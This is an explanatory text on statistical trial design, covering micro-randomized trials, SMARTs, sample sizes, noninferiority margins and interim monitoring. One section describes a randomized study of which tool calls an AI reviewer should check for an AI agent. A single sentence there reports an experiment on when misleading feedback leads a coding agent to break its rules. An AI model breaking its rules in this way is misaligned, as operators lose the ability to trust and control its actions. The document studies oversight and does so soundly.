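Finally, the proximal outcome is whatever the action is meant to change in the short term. For HeartSteps, it was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The long-term goal, which researchers call the distal outcome, was for people to reach and keep up about 150 minutes of moderate activity a week.

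*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes HeartSteps, which enrolled only 37 adults. But together they could be randomized up to 7,770 times to receive a walking suggestion or not. Analysts can compare the same person at moments with and without a suggestion, so a few dozen participants may be enough to detect a small short-term effect.

### The causal excursion effect

The main quantity that these trials estimate is the causal excursion effect. It is the average difference in the proximal outcome between taking an action at a decision point and not taking it, among people who are available, when the trial's own randomization has determined all earlier actions. In symbols,

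CEEₜ(s) = E[Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Sₜ = s, Iₜ = 1]

where Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of actions that the trial assigned before decision t, and Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, a) is the potential outcome if action a follows that sequence. Iₜ = 1 means that the person is available. Sₜ is any feature of the moment that the investigators want to examine, such as the weather. If they leave it out, the formula gives an average over all available people at decision t.

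Many proximal outcomes are yes-or-no events, such as whether someone opens an app. For these, Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, use the logarithm of a ratio and allow for several versions of a message:

CEEₜₖ(s) = log { E[Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, k) | Sₜ = s, Iₜ = 1] / E[Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Sₜ = s, Iₜ = 1] }

If 30 percent of people open the app after message k and 20 percent open it without a message, the ratio is 1.5 and the effect is about 0.41.

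The "excursion" is a brief departure from the trial's policy. When the outcome takes longer to appear, later decision points may fall inside the measurement window. In that case, Lin and Qian compare acting now and then doing nothing for the rest of the window with doing nothing throughout. Only people who received nothing at the later points provide direct evidence for this comparison, so the analyst applies inverse probability weights, as in a SMART.

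The size of the effect depends on how often the trial acts. Suppose a suggestion adds 60 steps when people receive one a day, but only 10 when they receive four a day and have begun to ignore them. Trials with these two schedules would get very different results, and both would be correct. Developers can learn from the effect whether the policy should act more or less often in a given situation than the trial did. Lin and Qian point out that the effect is not a comparison of always acting with never acting.

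The people included in the average can also change over time. Klasnja and colleagues expected that users who found HeartSteps annoying would snooze it repeatedly and drop out of the available group. A suggestion could then seem to become more effective over six weeks only because the people who disliked it were no longer available. They recommend estimating how the effect changes over time and studying what predicts availability.

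Short-term success may not lead to the long-term result. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, studied 25 psychotherapy students who practiced with AI-simulated patients. After each session, the system randomly chose one of four review exercises. On a seven-point scale, students rated the exercise that combined AI feedback with reflection on particular responses 1.29 points more useful than a general reflection without feedback (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). But in the next session after that exercise, students asked fewer strong questions, according to an automated measure. Neither result is firm, because students gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed a possible drawback.

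### Combining slow and fast randomization

Many programs make some decisions much more often than others. A clinic might decide every few months whether a patient needs a counselor, while an app decides every day whether to send a message. *Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs* (Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey, 2026) analyzes trials that randomize both the frequent and the infrequent decisions. Its example is M-Bridge, a study of heavy drinking among 591 first-year college students.

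For the slow part, M-Bridge randomized students to start a web-based program either before the fall semester or during its first month. Students then reported their drinking every two weeks. The study re-randomized the 158 who reported heavy drinking to receive either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to talk to an online health coach. For the fast part, it randomized whether the prompt before each survey emphasized benefits to the student or to other people.

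Li and colleagues define four effects. Two are averages: the difference between slow regimes averaged over the prompts, and the difference between prompts averaged over the regimes. The other two hold one part fixed, and so show whether the parts work better in some combinations than in others. For example, the effect of a prompt under a fixed regime d is

E[Yₜ₊₁(d, (Āₜ₋₁, 1)) − Yₜ₊₁(d, (Āₜ₋₁, 0))]

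An ordinary micro-randomized analysis would include only students still eligible for prompts. M-Bridge stopped sending prompts to students once they reported heavy drinking, and the timing of the web program may have affected which students reported it. Students still eligible after starting the program early might therefore differ from those still eligible after starting late, even though the original groups were comparable. Li and colleagues avoid this bias by averaging over all students and treating the prompt as having no effect on those who could not receive it.

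The analysis applied the method to 428 of the students. At week two, an early start was associated with a lower maximum number of drinks in a day if the prompts emphasized benefits to others, but with a higher maximum if they emphasized benefits to the student. Both differences had disappeared by week eight. Among the slow regimes, a late start followed by the email had the lowest average maximum, at 3.4 drinks (95 percent interval 2.25 to 4.62), and a late start followed by the coach had the highest, at 4.5 (3.30 to 5.83). The intervals overlap heavily and the analysis did not adjust for missing survey answers, so M-Bridge is better evidence that the method is workable than that any of these regimes is best.

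### Randomizing the review of an AI agent's actions

An AI agent also makes many decisions during a task. It may look up a customer, read an order, cancel it and issue a refund. Each step is a tool call, which is a request to another piece of software. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which calls to check before they take effect. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used micro-randomization to test which checks improve results.

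Their main experiment used τ-bench Retail, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a store's rules. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the researchers froze the proposal and randomly assigned it, with probability 1/2, to either review or direct execution. The reviewer was another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which saw the store's rules and the conversation but could not query the database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The researchers randomized the agent's next proposal in the same way. The outcome was whether the agent successfully completed the whole task.

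The researchers ran 228 tasks ten times each with two agents, one based on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and the other on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave 2,280 trajectories per agent. An agent in difficulty may make more calls and therefore receive more reviews, so simply comparing trajectories that had many reviews with those that had few would be misleading, as it can be with hospital records.

### Three ways to define the value of a review

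A review can change everything the agent does later, so its value depends on what happens to later calls. Take an invented agent that makes two calls per task, with these success rates:

| | Second call executed directly | Second call reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| First call executed directly | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| First call reviewed | 75 percent | 80 percent |

Reviewing the first call raises success by 15 points if nobody reviews the second, but by only 5 points if somebody does. Reviewing both raises success by 20 points, less than the 30 points the separate gains add up to, because the two reviews can catch some of the same errors.

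Statisticians call the effect of changing one decision a blip. For a call with history h, Sawarni and colleagues define it as

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h]

where 1 means review, 0 means direct execution, and π is the policy that decides on later reviews. They average these effects over a group of calls, G, such as all proposed cancellations, and define three quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it requires |
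|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomized continuation | Reviewing one call in G while coin tosses still decide all later reviews | The basic conditions below |
| Blip with no later intervention | Reviewing one call in G and nothing afterward | The basic conditions and a correct model of how the effect of review varies |
| Policy gain | Reviewing every call in G throughout the task, compared with never reviewing any call | The basic conditions and a correct model of how the effect of review varies |

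For the first call in the invented example, the blip with randomized continuation is 10 points, halfway between 5 and 15. The blip with no later intervention is 15 points. If G contains both calls, the policy gain is 20 points.

The conditions are the same as for patient data: consistency, positivity, no unmeasured confounding, and no effect of one trajectory on another. The coin tosses ensure positivity and prevent unmeasured confounding, and running each simulation separately makes it unlikely that trajectories affect one another.

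Sawarni and colleagues estimate the blip with randomized continuation by augmented inverse probability weighting. For each call, a model predicts the chance of success with and without review. The analyst takes the difference between the predictions, then corrects it using the actual outcome Y:

score = m(h,1) − m(h,0) + (A/e)(Y − m(h,1)) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m(h,0))

Here m is the prediction, A is 1 if the call went to review, and e is the probability of review. Suppose the model predicts 70 percent success with review and 60 percent without, but the true figures are 80 and 60. Reviewed calls will then have an average score of 30 points and unreviewed calls 10. The overall average is 20, which is the true effect even though the model predicted 10. Poor predictions only reduce precision, as in the ADAPT-R analysis.

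The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few trajectories follow the policy of interest from start to finish. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a structural nested mean model, which assumes that the effect of a review depends in a specified way on features such as the proposed tool and whether an earlier call returned an error. They divide each retail task into four phases and estimate the effects of reviews in the last phase first. They then adjust the final outcomes to what the model implies would have happened if the policy of interest had been followed in that phase, and repeat the process for the phase before. If the model leaves out an important feature, the estimates can be wrong and the confidence intervals may be unreliable.

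The same effects give the value of a whole review policy:

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ {π(Hₜ) − Aₜ} b(Hₜ; π)]

The formula averages over the randomized trajectories. It adds the effect of a review wherever the policy would have reviewed a call but the coin toss assigned no review, and subtracts it in the reverse case. In the invented example, average success under randomization is 72.5 percent. For a policy that reviews both calls, correcting for the missing reviews adds an average of 5 points for the second call and 2.5 for the first. The total is 80 percent, which matches the table of success rates.

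### What the agent experiments found

For the GPT-5 nano agent, the estimated effects of review on retail tasks were positive for both calls that read information and calls that changed it. The intervals were above zero for order cancellations and item changes but included zero for payment changes. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, the average effect across all reading calls was close to zero, but reviewing one type of reading call, requests for account details, had a positive effect with an interval above zero.

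Sawarni and colleagues also checked the model by running nine review policies directly. Each policy reviewed every call of one type, such as requests for order details, and no others. The researchers ran each policy 456 times with the GPT-5 nano agent and compared the measured gain with the model's estimate from the 2,280 randomized trajectories. Both the measured and estimated gains were positive for all nine policies. The measured gain fell inside the model's 95 percent interval for eight of the nine, and the intervals from the two methods overlapped for all nine.

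This is encouraging, particularly since the nine direct tests took 4,104 runs and the same randomized data can be used to evaluate many other policies. But the direct estimates are noisy. If about half of all tasks succeed, a comparison between two sets of 456 independent runs has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the check could detect a large error in the model but might miss an error of a few points.

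The researchers repeated the review experiment in ToolSandbox, where an agent operates a simulated phone with 33 tools. The outcome was a score for how closely the agent met the task's requirements. For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing a call in the category "time and calculations" raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Reviewing a call to one tool in that category, which converts a date and time into a timestamp, raised it by an estimated 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Both estimates are blips with randomized continuation. The timestamp tool looks like a good target for review, but an operator who saw only the category result might have ignored it.

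The timestamp result could still be due to chance, because Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of calls without adjusting the intervals for the number of comparisons. If review had no effect on any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero on average. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using such results to choose targets for a separate randomized trial with comparisons specified in advance. In another experiment, they used the same design to study when misleading feedback is most likely to make a coding agent break its rules.

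### Deciding where to relax review

These experiments measure the value of reviewing an action, which is different from the value of the agent. Review may have no effect because the agent never makes a mistake, or because the reviewer cannot recognize its mistakes. The calculations also estimate how often the agent succeeds without review, but they don't compare the agent with another agent or with human staff. Health researchers make a similar distinction. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (2026), a micro-randomized trial in people with high blood pressure, contrasts its design, which tests a component of a program, with ordinary randomized trials, which test the whole program.

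An operator can still use the results to allocate reviewers' time, for example by giving cancellations priority if review helps with them much more than with catalog searches. Sawarni and colleagues suggest publishing such estimates as a ranking of decisions by the effect of reviewing them. Removing a review requires stronger evidence, and an interval that includes zero is not enough. The interval for "time and calculations" is compatible with no benefit, but also with a benefit of 3.8 points per reviewed call. Reviews of rarely used tools had even wider intervals. If an operator kept only the reviews whose intervals excluded zero, a smaller experiment would lead to less review just because it had collected less data.

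It is better to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then relax review only if the whole interval for the loss lies below that limit. The comparison also has to match the decision. Sawarni and colleagues compare each policy with no review, but an operator who now reviews every call needs to know what would happen if one type of review stopped and the rest continued. In the invented example, reviewing the first call gains 15 points over no review, but an operator who already reviews both calls would lose only 5 points by dropping the first review. The randomized data can also be used to estimate that loss, though the estimate would again depend on the model.

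Average task success may also be the wrong measure for some actions, because it gives a failed address change the same weight as a large mistaken refund. A few thousand simulated tasks may also contain no example of a rare but very harmful error. The experiments randomized only tool calls, so they don't estimate the value of checking what the agent tells customers. They also used fairly small models, simulated users and an AI reviewer, so an operator with a stronger agent or human reviewers would need to collect new data.

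An operator could do this by randomizing which calls are reviewed in live use, and could review more than half of them. If 90 percent of calls were reviewed, the comparison would need roughly 2.8 times as many calls as an even split for the same precision, because the variance is approximately proportional to 1/e + 1/(1 − e), where e is the probability of review. The operator could always review the most dangerous actions, but the experiment would then provide no evidence about whether those reviews were needed.

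## How many participants does a trial need?

A trial with too few participants will often miss a real improvement, while one with too many exposes people unnecessarily to an unproven policy. Investigators set three quantities before anyone enrolls and use them to choose the number of participants.

The false-positive rate, α, is the chance of declaring a difference between two policies that are equally good. Most trials set it at 5 percent. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size, and the usual target is 80 percent. The standardized effect, δ, is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a trial that compared an insulin-dosing system with physicians. The share of time that patients' blood sugar stayed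 in the target range had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so an effect of δ = 0.3 would be about 5 points, or 70 minutes a day.

### Two groups, randomized once

Suppose investigators split N people equally between a new policy and usual care. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, investigators declare a difference if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short half the time. To reach 80 percent power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for N gives

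N = 4(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

where β is the chance of missing the difference, and the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. For δ = 0.3, N is 4 × 7.85 / 0.09, or 349 people.

Halving the effect the trial is designed to detect quadruples the number of participants needed, to about 1,400. Raising the power to 90 percent increases it much less, to 467. To allow for dropout, investigators should divide the original number by the share of people they expect to finish, so if 13 percent leave, they need to enroll 401. The extra people restore the trial's precision, but they don't remove the bias that arises if people leave one group for different reasons than the other. Checking the results repeatedly while the trial is running also raises the number needed.

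### What a second randomization costs

In a SMART, fewer people follow each policy. Take the most common design, in which investigators re-randomize only non-responders, all the coin tosses are fair, and a share r of people respond to the first treatment. For any one embedded regime, rN/2 people respond to its first treatment and get a weight of 2. Another (1 − r)N/4 don't respond, draw its second treatment and get a weight of 4. The sums needed for the effective sample size are

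Σw = 2 × rN/2 + 4 × (1 − r)N/4 = N

Σw² = 4 × rN/2 + 16 × (1 − r)N/4 = 2N(2 − r)

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is therefore N / [2(2 − r)]. In the alcohol trial, with 400 people and a 40 percent response rate, it is 125, as before. A two-group trial has N/2 people on each policy, so a SMART needs 2 − r times as many people for the same precision. With r = 0.4, the required sample size rises from 349 to 559.

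Seewald, Kidwell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size considerations for comparing dynamic treatment regimens*, published the same multiplier for comparing two regimes that begin with different treatments, and list exactly 559 people for this case. If the two first treatments have different response rates, the formula uses the average of the two multipliers. The derivation assumes outcomes vary about as much among responders as among non-responders. When Seewald and colleagues simulated trials that moderately violated a version of this assumption, power with 559 people fell from 80 to 79 percent.

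The table gives the numbers for 80 percent power, a 5 percent false-positive rate, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.4.

| Design | Multiplier | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one randomization | 1 | 349 |
| SMART that re-randomizes non-responders to only one of the first treatments | 1.3 | 454 |
| SMART that re-randomizes all non-responders | 1.6 | 559 |
| SMART that re-randomizes everyone once | 2 | 698 |
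| Four stages, with everyone randomized two ways at each | 8 | 2,791 |

In the four-stage trial, only one person in 16 follows a given regime from start to finish, compared with one in two in the two-group trial. Investigators therefore need eight times as many people, about 2,800. A ten-stage trial would need about 179,000 because, as in the coin-flip clinic, so few people would follow any given regime.

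Some trials have to randomize whole clinics or wards, for example because a hospital installs an AI system for all its doctors at once. NeCamp, Kilbourne and Almirall (2016), in *Comparing cluster-level dynamic treatment regimens using sequential, multiple assignment, randomized trials*, found that the SMART multiplier still ranges from 1 if everyone responds to 2 if nobody does. But patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. With m patients per ward and a correlation of c between their outcomes, the total number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. For 20 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.05, the two-group trial needs about 680 people instead of 349.

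The multiplier compares a SMART with a trial of only two regimes. A trial that gave each of the four regimes its own group would need 698 people to compare any two of them, while the SMART needs 559 because each responder counts toward two regimes. *Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART) to identify optimal sequences*, a simulation study of telemedicine programs for people starting insulin, also found that a SMART was more likely to identify the best regime than a comparable multi-group trial with the same number of participants.

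Most completed SMARTs are smaller than this. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* found a median of 360 participants. With a 40 percent response rate, 360 people give only 61 percent power to detect a difference of 0.3 between whole regimes. Investigators often choose the sample size for a simpler comparison. *Remote Access to Urinary Incontinence Treatments for Women Veterans*, for example, describes a SMART whose sample size was based on comparing the first treatments. The investigators calculated that they needed 158 to 200 people to detect effects of 0.40 to 0.45, essentially the number a two-group trial would need, and they enrolled 286 to allow for 30 percent dropout. This was enough to compare first treatments, but such a trial may not be large enough to rank the full sequences.

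### Ways to need fewer people

Investigators can adjust for characteristics that predict the outcome, such as age or initial severity of illness. If these explain a quarter of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs about a quarter fewer people, or 419 instead of 559. The characteristics must be measured before the first randomization.

Measuring the outcome several times also reduces the number of participants needed. Seewald and colleagues consider a trial that measures everyone at the start, just before the second randomization and at the end. If any two measurements of the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.6 reduces it from 559 to 358. This reduction overlaps with the one from adjusting for participants' characteristics, because the first measurement is one of the best predictors of the last.

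The risk is guessing the correlation too high, which makes the trial too small. In many illnesses, measurements far apart in time are less correlated than those close together. When Seewald and colleagues simulated outcomes with this pattern, the trial with 358 people had only 70 percent power. They advise erring toward low values for both the correlation and the response rate.

Comparing people with themselves, as micro-randomized trials do, can reduce the number of participants even further. If a person's outcomes under two actions have a correlation of 0.6, then 70 people who each try both actions once provide as much power as 349 people split into two separate groups. This comparison works only if the first action's effect has worn off before the second action begins, and it measures the effect of an action rather than the value of a policy.

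A trial also needs far fewer participants if it tests one policy instead of searching for the best. Four regimes can be paired in six ways. If investigators divide an overall false-positive rate of 5 percent equally among the six comparisons, they need about 860 people for pairs that begin with different treatments. A search is also harder to plan, because the number of people needed depends on how the estimates for the regimes vary together. *Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a convenient but wrong assumption about this leads to an estimate of about 100 people, when the trial needs 400 to 450.

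A confirmatory trial of one fixed policy against usual care needs only the original 349 people. A program that runs a SMART first still has to recruit for both trials, but it can follow Murphy's advice and tolerate more false positives in the SMART. Accepting a false-positive rate of 20 percent reduces the SMART's sample size from 559 people to 321.

### Planning with simulated trials

The formulas take a few round numbers as inputs, and real trials are more complicated. In *Simulation-Based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (July 2026), Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues propose using data from a small pilot trial to simulate the full one. They fit statistical models to the pilot data, generate artificial participants, and run the simulated SMART 1,000 times at each of a range of sizes. The power at each size is the share of runs that detect the difference.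 The simulation allows the two initial treatments to have different response rates and includes dropout at each stage.

One example is a pilot of self-management support for 48 cancer patients, supplemented with baseline data from an earlier trial of 245 patients. For a standardized effect of 0.2 and 80 percent power, a standard calculator gave a sample size of 1,232, including an allowance for dropout, while simulations gave between 1,300 and 1,400. For an effect of 0.5, the calculator gave 201 and the simulations gave between 300 and 400. The second gap is proportionally much larger, so the calculator may not be close enough when investigators expect a large effect.

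The simulations also showed that the response rate and the size of the effect can depend on each other. Petrakos and colleagues tried a stricter definition of response, which reduced the share of responders from 52 to 13 percent for one first treatment and from 71 to 33 percent for the other. If the effect size had stayed the same, the formula would have required a larger trial. But under the stricter definition more people moved on to motivational interviewing, which only one of the two strategies offered, so the strategies differed more and the trial needed fewer people. Because the models were based on just 48 patients, this result is a reason to examine the definition of response carefully rather than firm evidence for the stricter one.

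*Sample size estimation for comparing dynamic treatment regimens in a SMART* (Yap, Dziak and colleagues, 2021) used simulation to plan comparisons of regimes when the outcome is a count recorded repeatedly. In a later paper, Petrakos and colleagues nevertheless knew of no earlier simulation tool for comparing two regimes with different first treatments. They also report, from a systematic review, that 96 percent of published SMART protocols had enough power only for comparisons within a single stage.

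### Planning a micro-randomized trial

Lin and Qian's August 2026 paper gives a sample-size method for micro-randomized trials with a yes-or-no outcome and several versions of an action. Earlier methods handled only a choice between acting and not acting. Investigators enter the power, the false-positive rate, the number of decision points, the chance of assigning each option, how often people are available, how often the outcome occurs without any action, and the effects they hope to detect.

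Lin and Qian illustrate it with Drink Less, an app for people who want to drink less alcohol. Its trial had 349 participants, coincidentally the same number as above, and lasted 30 days. At 8 pm each day, the app randomly sent a standard message, a message from a new set, or nothing. People were 3.62 times as likely to open the app in the next hour after a standard message as after no message, and 3.27 times as likely after a new one. Both effects were clear, but the difference between them could have been due to chance.

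A trial with 80 percent power to detect that difference would need 1,197 people, or 35,910 decision points. People opened the app 3.6 percent of the time without a message, so the two rates being compared would be roughly 11.8 and 13.0 percent. An ordinary calculation that treated every decision point as a separate person would give almost the same answer, 1,193 people. Repeated observations of one person are nearly as informative here as observations of different people, because randomization spreads each person's habits evenly over the three options. They would be less informative if the effects differed a lot from person to person.

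In simulations, the method kept the false-positive rate at its intended level even when its assumptions failed, but some wrong guesses reduced power. Lin and Qian recommend using the low end of the plausible range for the effects, availability and how often the outcome occurs without an action. They also recommend enrolling 10 to 20 percent more people if the options have unequal probabilities and earlier actions may change how much outcomes vary.

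### Harms too rare for an ordinary trial

A trial large enough to measure the average benefit of a policy can still miss a serious harm. Suppose that a harm occurs in a share p of people. The chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, Carter and Woolson (2004) use the exact expression in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. They also warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm.

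| People observed, none harmed | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 16, as in an early trial of a learned insulin policy | 17 percent |
| 175, one group of the 349-person trial | 1.7 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Small trials can rule out common harms. Carter and Woolson describe a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, investigators can be 90 percent confident that the rate of hearing loss with that treatment is below 31 percent.

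Planning for exactly 30,000 people would be optimistic. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, well under the limit, the chance of no cases in a trial of that size would be only 22 percent. For that chance to reach 80 percent, the true rate would have to be below about 1 in 134,000. A single case raises the upper bound to 1.6 in 10,000, and investigators would need about 47,000 people to bring it back down to the limit.

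The 30,000 also have to be separate cases. Giving 300 patients a hundred insulin doses each provides much weaker evidence, because a patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin is at risk with every dose, while other patients may never be at risk. The same is true when an AI agent repeats 300 test tasks a hundred times each. Investigators must also have looked for the harm thoroughly and for long enough. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies within subgroups. If only 60 people in a large trial have kidney disease and none of them is harmed, the rate of harm among such patients could still be 5 percent.

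The rule of three doesn't help when the harm also happens under usual care. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 in 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases among patients like these, so they added a comparison group. Such comparisons need very large groups when the harm is rare. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people under usual care, showing that a new policy doesn't double the rate would take more than 150,000 people in each group.

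### How much worse may the new policy be?

Many policies are worth using even if they don't beat current care. An insulin algorithm that does as well as a specialist could help a hospital that has no specialist. But a trial can't prove that two policies are exactly equal, so investigators set a noninferiority margin before the trial, which is the largest loss against the comparator that they will tolerate. They conclude that the new policy is noninferior if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the policies lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

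In the insulin trial, which had 149 patients, blood sugar was in range 76.4 percent of the time with the algorithm and 73.6 percent with physicians. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the algorithm's favor, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The algorithm passed because the investigators had set a margin of 6 points, meaning they would accept up to 86 more minutes a day outside the target range. With a margin of 2.5 points, or 36 minutes, the algorithm would have failed on the same data.

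The margin also determines the size of the trial. Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)*, show that the number depends on the distance between the margin and the true difference. For two groups, if M is the margin and d is the new policy's true advantage (negative if it is worse),

N = 4(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / (M + d)²

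The table applies this to time in range, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points and 80 percent power.

| Margin | New policy truly 2 points better | Truly equal | Truly 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 136 people | 241 | 541 |
| 3 points | 347 people | 962 | 8,652 |

Investigators with a small budget will be tempted to choose a wide margin or assume that their policy is better. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says it is "not good practice" to pick an arbitrary margin because a trial can achieve it, and strongly discourages changing the margin afterward. If no feasible trial could exclude an important loss, the investigators should admit that.

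A margin can serve two purposes, and each needs its own justification. One is to show that the new treatment is better than nothing when giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. Suppose the standard treatment beat placebo by 10 to 16 points in past trials (95 percent interval). The margin can't exceed 10, and a margin of 4 would preserve at least 60 percent of the 10-point minimum benefit. The other is to show that patients lose nothing important by switching from the standard treatment, so the margin has to reflect what the loss would mean to them.

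Ghosh and colleagues discuss a weight-loss SMART that compares coaching for everyone with coaching only for people who do poorly with an app. Its margin is 5.62 pounds, half of the 11.24-pound difference found between similar programs. Under the European draft, keeping half the benefit would not be enough to show that the loss is acceptable. The investigators would also have to explain why a 5.62-pound difference doesn't matter much to patients.

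Carelessness in a trial usually makes it harder to show that a treatment is better, but it can make noninferiority easier to show. If doctors often override a new algorithm, patients in both groups receive similar care and will have similar results, even if the algorithm's choices are worse. Investigators should report how often doctors followed the algorithm and compare that with the rate they expect in ordinary use.

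If each new version of a policy only has to be noninferior to the previous one within a margin of 2 points, five updates could lose almost 10 points in total even though each one stayed within its margin. Developers can avoid this by testing every version against the same original standard of care.

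## When may a trial stop early or favor the policy that is doing better?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that investigators analyze the results once, after everyone has finished. But a trial can run for years, and one policy may prove clearly better or clearly dangerous long before it ends. Investigators therefore plan to analyze the results while the trial is running, in what are called interim analyses, and write down beforehand what result would make them stop.

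Investigators can't repeat the usual test at each look at the data. If they test at the 5 percent level at two evenly spaced points and stop as soon as a result passes, the false-positive rate rises to about 8 percent. With five looks it is 14 percent, and with twenty it is 25 percent. Five separate trials would have a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive, but the looks within one trial share participants, so their false positives tend to occur together. With no limit on the number of looks, the difference is certain to pass 1.96 standard errors eventually, even if the policies are equally good.

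Unplanned looks at the results are even harder to correct for. Investigators who check because they heard good news from the wards can't say how often they would have checked if the news had come at other times.

### Boundaries for several looks

A group-sequential design uses a higher threshold at each look than a single-look trial would, so that the false-positive rate over the whole trial stays at 5 percent. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls. At look m of M, it is the final threshold multiplied by √(M/m). The table gives both sets of thresholds for five evenly spaced looks, in standard errors from zero.

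| Look | Share of results available | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40 percent | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60 percent | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80 percent | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100 percent | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but harder to reach significance if the trial runs to the end. A final difference of 2.2 standard errors would be significant in a trial with no interim looks, but not under Pocock's rule. To keep 80 percent power, the two-group trial that needed 349 people would need up to 429 with Pocock's thresholds, but only up to 359 with O'Brien and Fleming's.

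Recruitment is rarely regular enough for evenly spaced interim looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets therefore suggested in 1983 that investigators decide in advance how much of the 5 percent false-positive risk they may use by each point in the accumulation of data. A Pocock-like schedule uses about 3.1 percentage points by the time half the data are in, and an O'Brien–Fleming-like schedule uses about 0.6. Investigators can then move or add a look, provided that the results didn't prompt the change.

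A trial that stops early for benefit usually overestimates that benefit. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations. The first of five looks under Pocock's rule would include about 86 people, and the trial would stop only if the estimated effect were at least 0.52. O'Brien and Fleming's rule would require an estimate of about 1.08 at the first look. Investigators who stop early should therefore report an estimate that corrects for the stopping rule.

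### When many participants are only partway through

In a SMART, people enroll at different times and then go through several stages, so many have no final outcome yet at an interim analysis. *Interim Monitoring of Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials Using Partial Information* (Manschot, Laber and Davidian, 2022) simulated a trial of coping-skills training for cancer pain, based on a real trial's protocol. At an interim analysis on day 500, 51 percent of the planned participants had enrolled but only 35 percent had finished.

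A trial can also stop too late to reduce the number of people randomized. If the alcohol trial recruited its 400 people evenly over a year and measured outcomes a year after each person started, half of the outcomes would be available at month 18. By then, recruitment would have been over for six months, and every non-responder would already have had a second random assignment. Stopping at that point would only give investigators their answer sooner.

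*Interim Monitoring in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Wu, Wang and Wahed, 2021) tests whether all the embedded regimes are equally good, using only the people who have completed every stage. It weights these people by the inverse of their assignment probabilities, as in an ordinary SMART analysis. The paper's simulated trials have eight regimes and one interim look at half of the maximum sample. The table shows one scenario, designed for 90 percent power.

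| Design | Largest possible size | Average size | Chance of stopping at the interim look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim look | 225 | 225 | |
| Pocock | 252 | 198 | 43 percent |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 228 | 203 | 22 percent |

Wu and colleagues report that stopping early reduces the average sample size by 15 to 20 percent with Pocock's rule and by about 10 percent with the other. Their detailed results show reductions of 12 to 17 percent and 9 to 14 percent, respectively, compared with a SMART that has no interim look. False-positive rates ranged from 3.9 to 6.3 percent. The averages count only people whose outcomes were in the analysis. A real trial would usually save less because more people would have enrolled by then.

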